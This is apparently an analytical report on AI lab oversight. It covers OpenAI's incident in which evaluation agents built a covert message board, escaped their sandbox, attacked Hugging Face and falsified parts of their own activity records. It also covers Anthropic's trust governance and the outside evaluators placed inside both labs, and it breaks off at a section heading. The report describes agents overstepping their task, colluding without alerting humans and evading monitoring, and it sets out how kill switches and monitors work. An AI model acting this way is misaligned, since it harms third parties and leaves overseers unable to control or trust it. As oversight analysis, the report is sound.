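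Each agent was a copy of a model that was supposed to attempt one task alone in a sandbox. The agents found that they could leave notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software, and turned it into a message board. In less than a week in July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

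### Eight weeks of decisions

The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Wijk and colleagues' investigation also dates the start of the runs behind the attack to 7 July.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who decided what | What they knew | Supervisor known to have heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | First message on the agents' board | No known decision | No sign that staff had noticed | None |
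| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the board | Team unnamed; no known order to stop | An agent had also reached the internet against the rules | None |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff advise that stopping "was not required" | Agents in the test were using the server as a message board and to move through the network | None |
| 4–5 July | The server crashes | Security staff take it offline and rebuild it | Agents had gained administrator control, but the leaders handling the incident did not know of the board | None |
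| 7 July | Tests resume | OpenAI has not named who approved this | Staff had closed the holes they had found | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach | OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to check on its own data | Not that OpenAI's models were responsible | None |
| 19–20 July | A new alert | Responders stop the tests and notify Hugging Face | By 20 July, that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack | None named; staff reported to executives |
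| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The company | Its models had carried out the attack | The SSC, which was receiving regular briefings |

"None" means only that OpenAI has not named any supervisor who was told at that stage. OpenAI could have briefed the SSC privately, but this seems unlikely for the May and June warnings, because on 5 July its own incident response leaders did not know about the message board.

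The staff on call on 27 June knew more than those leaders did eight days later. They had traced the alert to the right evaluation and seen what the agents were using the server for. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff "determined" the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's word is "advised", which leaves open whether someone else made the decision and what that person was told. The company has not published the reasons. An agent scanning a network may not have looked alarming in a test of hacking.

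A critical commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, concludes that staff who saw the board decided not to interfere, halt work or report it to more senior staff. The published facts fit both this reading and a less deliberate failure, in which the team noticed something odd in May but did not realise that anyone else needed to know. OpenAI's own accounts differ on how much blame it accepts. Its technical report concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, uses "should have".

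Of the operators' decisions, the restart on 7 July is the one a supervisor could most plausibly have improved. Security staff had treated the crash as a break-in through faulty software. They removed a shared credential, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, and reported the flaw to the server's developer. Rebuilding the server also happened to erase the message board. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart and had set up a new board by the evening of 8 July.

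Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack alone. The crash forced a stop anyway, and the repair dealt only with the faults that staff understood. It would have been more useful to ask, before the restart, whether anyone had seen agents use the server this way, and two groups at OpenAI had. A committee member with no knowledge of network security could have asked this, but only after learning of the incident.

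By the time Hugging Face announced the breach, a supervisor's right to information from OpenAI would have helped little, because OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. It found out on 20 July, after its staff discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and Hugging Face confirmed that some matched those in its own investigation. OpenAI's staff did have the warnings from May and June, however, and could have passed them on.

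### Why a release veto did not reach the tests

The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a small number of its staff used. About 5% of the agents ran on test copies of the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had fewer safeguards than customers' versions. Neither the decision to continue on 27 June nor the restart on 7 July needed a release review, and it is unclear whether the SSC's other powers cover such decisions.

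Supervisors of releases also depend on tests like ExploitGym, the evaluation in this incident. OpenAI runs it to find out what a model can do before deciding which safeguards the model needs. A committee that asks for more evidence before approving a release may therefore cause more testing, which has its own risks and which the committee doesn't supervise.

The most important decision may have come before any of those in the table. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that stop its public models from helping with cyberattacks, because the filters would have hidden the models' full abilities. That was reasonable, but OpenAI also did not run its chain-of-thought monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning, on these evaluations. The monitors can raise an alarm without blocking the model's answers, so the test did not require leaving them off. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring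 on frontier training runs and staff's use of coding agents, which it considered riskier.

A supervisor could have questioned this arrangement months before the attack, but only if it had known that the most capable models were attempting cyberattacks in an environment with less monitoring than the company's ordinary coding work.

Public authorities were no more able to learn of the tests through a release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that European reporting rules may not cover a model used only inside a company.

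### What the outside investigators could examine

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

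Their mandate covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. None covered which staff let the tests continue or whom they told. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

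OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives them as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the formal scope began on 26 June, but nearly all the records they examined were from 7 July or later. The May sighting fell outside both periods. The 27 June alert fell within the formal scope, but the seven questions did not cover how staff had responded to it. The investigation therefore provided independent evidence about the agents, but nearly everything public about the operators' decisions still comes from OpenAI.

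OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information from the published report, but it could not stop the investigators from describing the general scope and terms of their work. It limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and they paraphrased others. The investigators were allowed to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important redactions that the text did not explain, and they wrote that it had not. This safeguard is useful because readers at least learn whether the investigators think the redactions distort the conclusions.

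Access improved over the three visits, mainly because the investigators kept checking what they had. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts of agents' work and then about 200 more. During the second visit, they took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. A larger check by OpenAI indicated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, they traced 99 to an agent in the collection.

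The extra records changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions. They found such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case they identified was a small experiment. They also concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI (2026) had emphasised the theft of solutions in its first disclosure.

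A lab cannot assume that its models will report one another. Many agents in the incident recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some thought it unethical. But the investigators found at most six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and the agent didn't try to in any of them.

The arrangement has value despite its limits. The investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth, received more than a thousand transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted, and published five weeks after the company disclosed its role. They described OpenAI as very forthcoming. They also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders after the next incident. This worry affected their judgement calls in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though they stood by their conclusions.

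A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence comparable to the National Transportation Safety Board's, which investigates US plane crashes, and suggested that the law might have to require this after serious incidents. METR has also called for deeper investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposals to search training data for similar behaviour and to remove parts of that data experimentally to see what caused the behaviour. These methods would explain more about the model, but an inquiry into the operators would also need staff messages, on-call records and the approval for the 7 July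 restart.

### Seven seconds per message

Three people working six eight-hour days have 144 hours in total, or about 7 seconds for each of 70,000 messages and files. The investigators' more detailed count of about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, with a few thousand entries left unclassified, gives almost the same answer.

The calculation leaves out work done away from OpenAI's offices, where the team wrote and revised much of the report. The team may also have worked more than eight hours a day on site, since the first visit began at 6:30 one evening and ended at 10 p.m. two days later. Doubling the time to allow for both would still give only about 15 seconds per item.

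Reading the transcripts would have taken far longer than reading the messages. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. In 144 hours the three investigators could have read about three transcripts of one million tokens each, out of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which searched the transcripts, classified behaviour and selected passages for people to read. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, too much to check thoroughly. One agent initially missed a large amount of data while preparing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expected that other errors remained.

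The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught any. They found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had written an innocent description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. A model from another developer might have had different biases, but using one would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor or running the model on OpenAI's own systems.

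Investigators can answer some questions without reading everything. Their sample of 100 messages was enough to show that the final collection was nearly complete. Sampling works less well for rare events. If one transcript in 1,300 contained a serious attempt to deceive staff, a random sample of 100 transcripts would have about an 8% chance of including it. Finding such a case depends on a reliable automated search and enough computing power to run it.

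OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could use its model. At their request, it raised the limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the third visit. The increase made the work possible, but another lab could slow an investigation considerably by keeping the limit low, even if it handed over every document requested.

### The committee's role and the August pause

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July is the earliest public sign that a supervisor was involved. The company had tightened controls on its research systems, which slowed research somewhat, and said it was regularly briefing the SSC on these controls and their effects. It also said the committee was overseeing its wider review. A week later it promised to take the completed review to the SSC and to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal group of company leaders.

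The technical report ends by saying that the investigation and repairs had been subject to the company's "established safety governance processes". It does not mention any question the committee asked, proposal it rejected or condition it set. The briefings, in which staff explained measures they were already taking, fit explanatory accountability. Committee members may have challenged those measures forcefully, but nothing published shows that they did.

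Shutting everything down took time even after OpenAI understood what had happened. Staff had reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the model's family, but they found and shut down another copy on 29 July. If they had told a committee on 23 July that the shutdown was complete, they would have been honest but wrong.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources to safety. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross the most serious threshold for cyber abilities in OpenAI's safety policy.

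The August pause shows that operators can stop valuable work without an outside order, though they might not have done so without the public embarrassment of July. OpenAI did not publish the exact dates of the pause, say who had approved it, or attribute it to the SSC. By the time of the announcement, outsiders had no chance to comment on when training should resume.

### The September pause and the November controls

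An incident on 20 September, in which a model reached a public chatbot, tested some of the new measures. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a person began reviewing the monitoring system's alert three minutes after it arrived. This was much faster than in July, but the run continued for more than two hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed, which may explain some of the delay.

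OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to a different problem, but TechSpot says OpenAI's incident report linked it to the escape on 20 September. As in August, no public account says a supervisory body ordered the pause or approved the restart.

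In November OpenAI described a more permanent set of controls. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the system. It also monitors frontier models in most settings. A model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before release. The review before internal use is more relevant here because it covers models that might never reach the public. It still comes too late to govern tests during the research stage, where oversight depends on the safety case for each job and the people watching it.

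Control Room addresses the mechanical part of the problem because it can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. A researcher or a monitoring system can give the order, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the monitor is itself an AI model and can send the order directly. Neither article describes the SSC, an outside evaluator or a regulator as able to give the order. A committee member who wanted to stop a test would apparently have to persuade or instruct somebody at OpenAI to do it.

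The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. In July the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Even a decision that took two hours could have prevented much of the damage. On 27 June a faster switch would not have helped, because the staff on call did not want to use one.

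OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts addresses that problem better because it makes a pause the default. The responders on 27 June had found that the alarm was real, so under this rule they should have paused the test. However, the alert might not have counted as severe enough, because it concerned suspicious activity inside OpenAI's network and not a confirmed escape.

OpenAI also ran the records of the July attack through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but detecting a known attack is easier than detecting a new one, and OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors for its own review. METR's separate assessment of the monitoring may provide stronger evidence. OpenAI has not published how often anyone has used Control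 Room to stop a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

OpenAI also promised that its incident plan would define which kinds of behaviour require escalation, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. One listed trigger is coordination between agents that are supposed to be separate, so a sighting like the one in late May should now be escalated beyond the team that made it. The published plan does not require staff to tell the SSC at any point. In November OpenAI wrote only that its decisions on whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. Under that wording, staff could still restart a test after a serious incident before any supervisor had heard about it.

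## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) supervises Anthropic mainly by choosing its directors. It usually has to work through the board and chief executive to change anything for staff running a test, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release itself. The trust's influence therefore depends heavily on whom it appoints and on whether anyone can take away its power to appoint directors.

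### How the trust elects directors

In an ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC), the shareholders elect the directors. Anthropic departed from this in 2023 by giving the trustees special Class T shares, which let them elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The increases depended on how much time had passed and how much money Anthropic had raised, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

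At the end of 2023, the trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors. Since February 2026, it has had the right to elect four of seven, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Anthropic kept this arrangement when it sold shares to the public in November. The table draws on Zinner and on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale.

| Share class | Who holds it | What the holder can vote on |
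|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT | Electing and removing four of the seven directors |
| F | A company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders | General matters, including the other three directors, with 50.1% of the vote |
| A | Public investors and others | The same general matters, with the remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

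Class T, F and E shares carry no right to profits. The founders can elect the other three directors even if every other shareholder objects. Each founder, including chief executive Dario Amodei, has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can normally decide, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

The trust's four of seven seats may give it less control than a majority normally would. Zinner notes that one of the four has an additional approval requirement. If someone outside the trust must give that approval, the trustees can fill only three seats by themselves, one short of a majority.

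An empty seat has a similar effect. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor loops (2026) examined the certificate of incorporation in force before the share sale. On 7 October the trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

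For more than four months, the trust had a right to a majority of the board but had only three of the six directors. Under that certificate, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's directors had wanted to delay a training run and the other three had not, Amodei could have decided the matter himself. He would presumably have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tied vote would not have removed him.

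### The trustees

The trust has five trustee seats, one of which was also vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on how many, and choose new trustees by majority vote. With four in office, any three can appoint the fifth.

The company has no published right to veto the trustees' choice, but the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee in advance. Companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange normally need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Amodei, one of the company's most senior managers, therefore hears in advance who might join the body that supervises her. She could use the notice to point out a real conflict of interest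 or to lobby against a critic.

The trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health. In Anthropic's announcement that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had become a trustee, Shah praised his background in law, governance and international affairs. Trustees with these backgrounds can judge whether a director is independent and competent, but may struggle to judge whether a sandbox is secure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

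Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, was an early trustee. He left the trust in April 2024, four months after another trustee, and critics complained later that year that nobody had replaced either of them. The trust also has no publicly known staff who could read technical reports for the trustees.

Vacancies matter more for the trust than for most supervisory bodies, because appointment is its main power. There can be good reasons for them. loops presumes that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest, and few people understand AI, can govern a company worth more than a trillion dollars and have no stake in a competitor. But the trust could keep a list of vetted candidates, so that one resignation doesn't leave it without its majority for months.

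### What the trust hears and what it can do directly

The certificate that loops examined required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring a majority of the company's shares. This was a stronger right than the briefings and prompt notices in Anthropic's safety policy. The purpose, loops presumes, was to let the trust's directors try to prevent these actions.

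Few of the AI supervisors in this comparison get advance notice of this kind, which resembles the "critical points" that Morden wanted Toronto's police chief to bring to the board. But giving another organisation a model is different from launching a product that runs on it. Neither example in loops would cover an ordinary launch, a training run, or the restart of a test after a sandbox escape. The trustees might hear about those in a briefing, with no fixed deadline.

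The trust has some powers that don't depend on directors. It can request an outside review of a Risk Report and, in marginal-risk cases, withhold its approval. It also advises the board and the company's leaders on the benefits and risks of AI. This advice probably carries extra weight because its recipients know the trust can change the board. Libnanews reports that the trust does not run daily operations or set strategy in the board's place.

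The trust's appointments are the easiest part of its record for outsiders to examine. According to Anthropic, Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows an industry in which companies must satisfy a regulator before they can sell anything. He and Liddell, both chosen by the trust, are the only members of the board's safety and risk committee, the committee closest to the trust's concerns. However, two people with other careers can't follow every test, and outsiders can't tell from their appointments alone what they have asked or changed.

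### From a trustee's concern to a changed decision

Suppose the hypothetical sandbox escape described earlier happened at Anthropic. A trustee who thinks the team should look for a second hole before it restarts the test on Wednesday afternoon would have to take roughly these steps.

1. The trustee has to learn of the escape. Unless someone at Anthropic volunteers the news, this may not happen until the next briefing.
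2. The trustee calls a manager, or persuades the other trustees to give formal advice. If the manager agrees to wait, the matter ends here, possibly within an hour.
3. If the manager refuses, the trustees go to the directors they elected. These directors have to listen to the company's side as well and reach their own view.
4. The directors look for a majority. On a full board, all four of the trust's directors would have to agree if the other three were opposed.
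5. The board instructs the chief executive, who instructs the team. If he refuses, the board can dismiss him.
6. If the trust's own directors won't act, the trustees can remove them and elect others, who then have to learn about the problem and find a majority themselves.

Only the second step is fast enough for Wednesday afternoon, and it relies on persuasion. The later steps could take weeks, and the last could take months if the trust had no replacement ready, by which time the test would be over.

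The slower steps are better suited to setting rules than to making single decisions. After learning of one escape, the trust's directors could press for a policy that requires someone outside the team to inspect the repair before any test restarts, and requires staff to report every escape to the safety and risk committee within a day. The next trustee with a concern would then start with better information, and the team would know to wait without being told. Evaluators working inside the company, such as METR's, could help the trustees check whether staff followed the policy.

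The trust's directors also have a lot of legal freedom to support such a rule. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, they are protected from liability if they make an informed and disinterested decision after considering shareholders, the people the company affects, and its public purpose.

The same freedom protects a director who considers the danger and votes to go ahead. Experts interviewed for Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* thought the company had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. If the law lets a director vote either way, the choice of director matters a great deal, which is the best argument for letting people without shares in the company make that choice.

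Courts are unlikely to supply the missing pressure. Investors can sue the board for neglecting the public benefit if they hold 2% of the stock or $2 million worth of it. At the offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, so a fund concerned about safety could afford enough stock to sue. But people who own no shares cannot sue on this basis, and judges would have very few earlier rulings to guide them.

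### Who can change the trust

Anthropic's original design included a failsafe that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Critics objected that outsiders could not assess this failsafe without knowing how large the supermajority had to be, and worried that a few big investors might be able to meet the threshold.

The company's founding documents have since changed several times. Under an early version, amendments affecting the trust required both a specified shareholder vote and the support of 75% of the board, according to the analysis *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. On a board of five with three directors chosen by the trust, an amendment would have needed four votes, at least two of them from the trust's directors. But according to the same analysis, the Trust Agreement, which Anthropic had not published,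 might have allowed changes by another route.

loops found no clause in the September 2026 version that let shareholders override the trust. Turning its special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several share classes. loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the Trust Agreement, which was still secret. The certificate also referred to an unpublished Voting Agreement. The trust appears to be a party to it, and it could conceivably commit the trustees to choose directors in a particular way.

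The share sale brought a new arrangement that, on thezvi's reading of the registration statement, lets the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees vote through Class E shares, which Anthropic distributes almost entirely in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity.

This protects the trust from investors. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the sale and Google 13.4%, but neither can vote those shares on general matters. A hostile fund that bought every Class A share on the market still couldn't outvote the founders. Anthropic's filing described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Their record gives this some support, since all seven left OpenAI to start a company with a stronger emphasis on safety and have promised to give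 away 80% of their wealth.

It also means the people under supervision can overrule their supervisor. The founders include the chief executive and the president, and the employees include the operators who run the tests. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder held between 241 million and 245 million shares at the end of September, counting some stock options. At the offer price, each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion. Even after giving away 80%, a founder would keep about $4 billion, and a long delay could reduce that amount.

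Two large groups would have to agree to overrule the trust, so no single executive could do it. This is a safeguard in normal times, but it would be weaker in a crisis like the one at OpenAI in 2023, when 97% of the staff signed a letter against the board within days. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign, whereas Anthropic's could vote with the founders to overrule the trust.

The founders' privileges can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further period of 450 days begins. When that period ends, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it, and the employees' special shares expire. The trust would keep its right to elect most of the board, and ordinary shareholders would elect the rest. This might strengthen the trust's position, but it could be decades away.

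### The case for leaving operations to directors

After OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic had divided the roles that OpenAI's board combined. Its directors can dismiss managers but have to consider shareholders, and its trustees, who have no financial stake, can't dismiss managers.

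In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, a spokesperson said that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even once it elected most of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the same limit in the 2026 filing. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim, but she thought something like the Altman episode could still happen there. The trust can now elect four directors, who could dismiss Amodei if they all agreed, so Hadfield's answer seems more accurate than Israel's.

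This division of roles makes sense for individual operational decisions. Directors can question managers at board meetings and are legally responsible for their decisions. Five trustees with little technical support would be poorly equipped to order a team to stop a test, and engineers might reasonably resent an order from people who had read only a summary.

But this argument, like the one in Toronto, is about giving orders. Sending the trustees the same incident reports as the board, on the same day, would leave every decision with the directors and managers. It would also help the trustees judge the directors they had chosen, since they would know what those directors had heard and could ask what they did about it.

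The argument also doesn't justify keeping the trust's agreements secret. loops asked Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement and the Voting Agreement, and thought the share sale might lead it to do so. Publishing them would show whether the trustees are free to choose directors as they see fit, and exactly how many founders, employees or shareholders it takes to overrule them, though it would not give the trustees power over any test.

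## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's trustees and the directors on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) depend on staff for nearly everything they know about a test. In the autumn of 2026 both companies began letting outside researchers see more for themselves. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from METR were working inside the company, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. These embedded evaluators see much more than outsiders did a year earlier, but the extent of their access depends on contracts that each lab negotiated separately.

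### From reading reports to testing systems

In 2025, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had given assessors early versions and final launch candidates of its o3 model. It reported their findings "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to decide what was relevant.

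That August METR began reviewing a draft report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team read the unredacted draft and an internal critique of it, and questioned Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. The team also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, such as that the model had never been seen deliberately underperforming on tests.

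One of Anthropic's answers on the checklist was doubtful. If a developer penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, and anyone monitoring that reasoning will see less. Anthropic first answered that its training had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had no power to compel this and relied on Anthropic's cooperation.

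METR also wanted to check the written answers against what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication, and Anthropic made no changes.

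METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk was low. It was more critical of a later report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields.

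By November 2026, METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, according to METR's *Updates*. The three most recent appeared roughly two to three months after the reports they assessed, too late to affect most of the decisions those reports covered.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and to non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report on "rogue deployments", which are groups of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small rogue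 deployment but could not make it highly robust against security measures.

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. But any company could have quietly withdrawn before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth did. METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A reader commented below the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

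That was a fair description of early 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, the companies needed evaluators more. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking support from a handful of small groups that had received little attention in the industry until recently.

### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitoring system

The exercises that most resembled embedded evaluation were tests of the labs' internal monitoring. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems. METR and Redwood Research then each sent a researcher to OpenAI to do the same from 21 July to 11 August.

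Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not disclose it on their own. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

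Keeping the full report private was sensible, because a detailed list of weaknesses would help an attacker or a misbehaving model. The ban on disclosing redactions is harder to defend. METR could have said that OpenAI removed material about a particular subsystem, and explained whether the removal mattered, without revealing how to exploit anything. OpenAI gave more freedom to comment on its redactions to the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, who were at OpenAI during some of the same weeks.

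### Anthropic's terms for METR

Dario Amodei promised in a September essay to bring evaluators inside Anthropic. The negotiations were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open late in the talks.

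Under the agreement, METR's six staff have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR's staff may not access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

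METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. If Anthropic removed a paragraph to avoid embarrassment, METR could say the removal was unjustified, but readers still wouldn't see the paragraph.

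Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic has put its evaluators in three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is here, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge.
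- The top tier has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access.

Anthropic also said that evaluators of frontier models need expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. SecureBio lacks the freedom to publish. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. It was also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

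Neither Reuters nor Infobae mentions how long METR will stay or whether Anthropic can end the arrangement early. The right to publish an unwelcome finding is less useful if the company can respond by cutting off access to the evidence for the next one, which a bank can't do to its examiners.

### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

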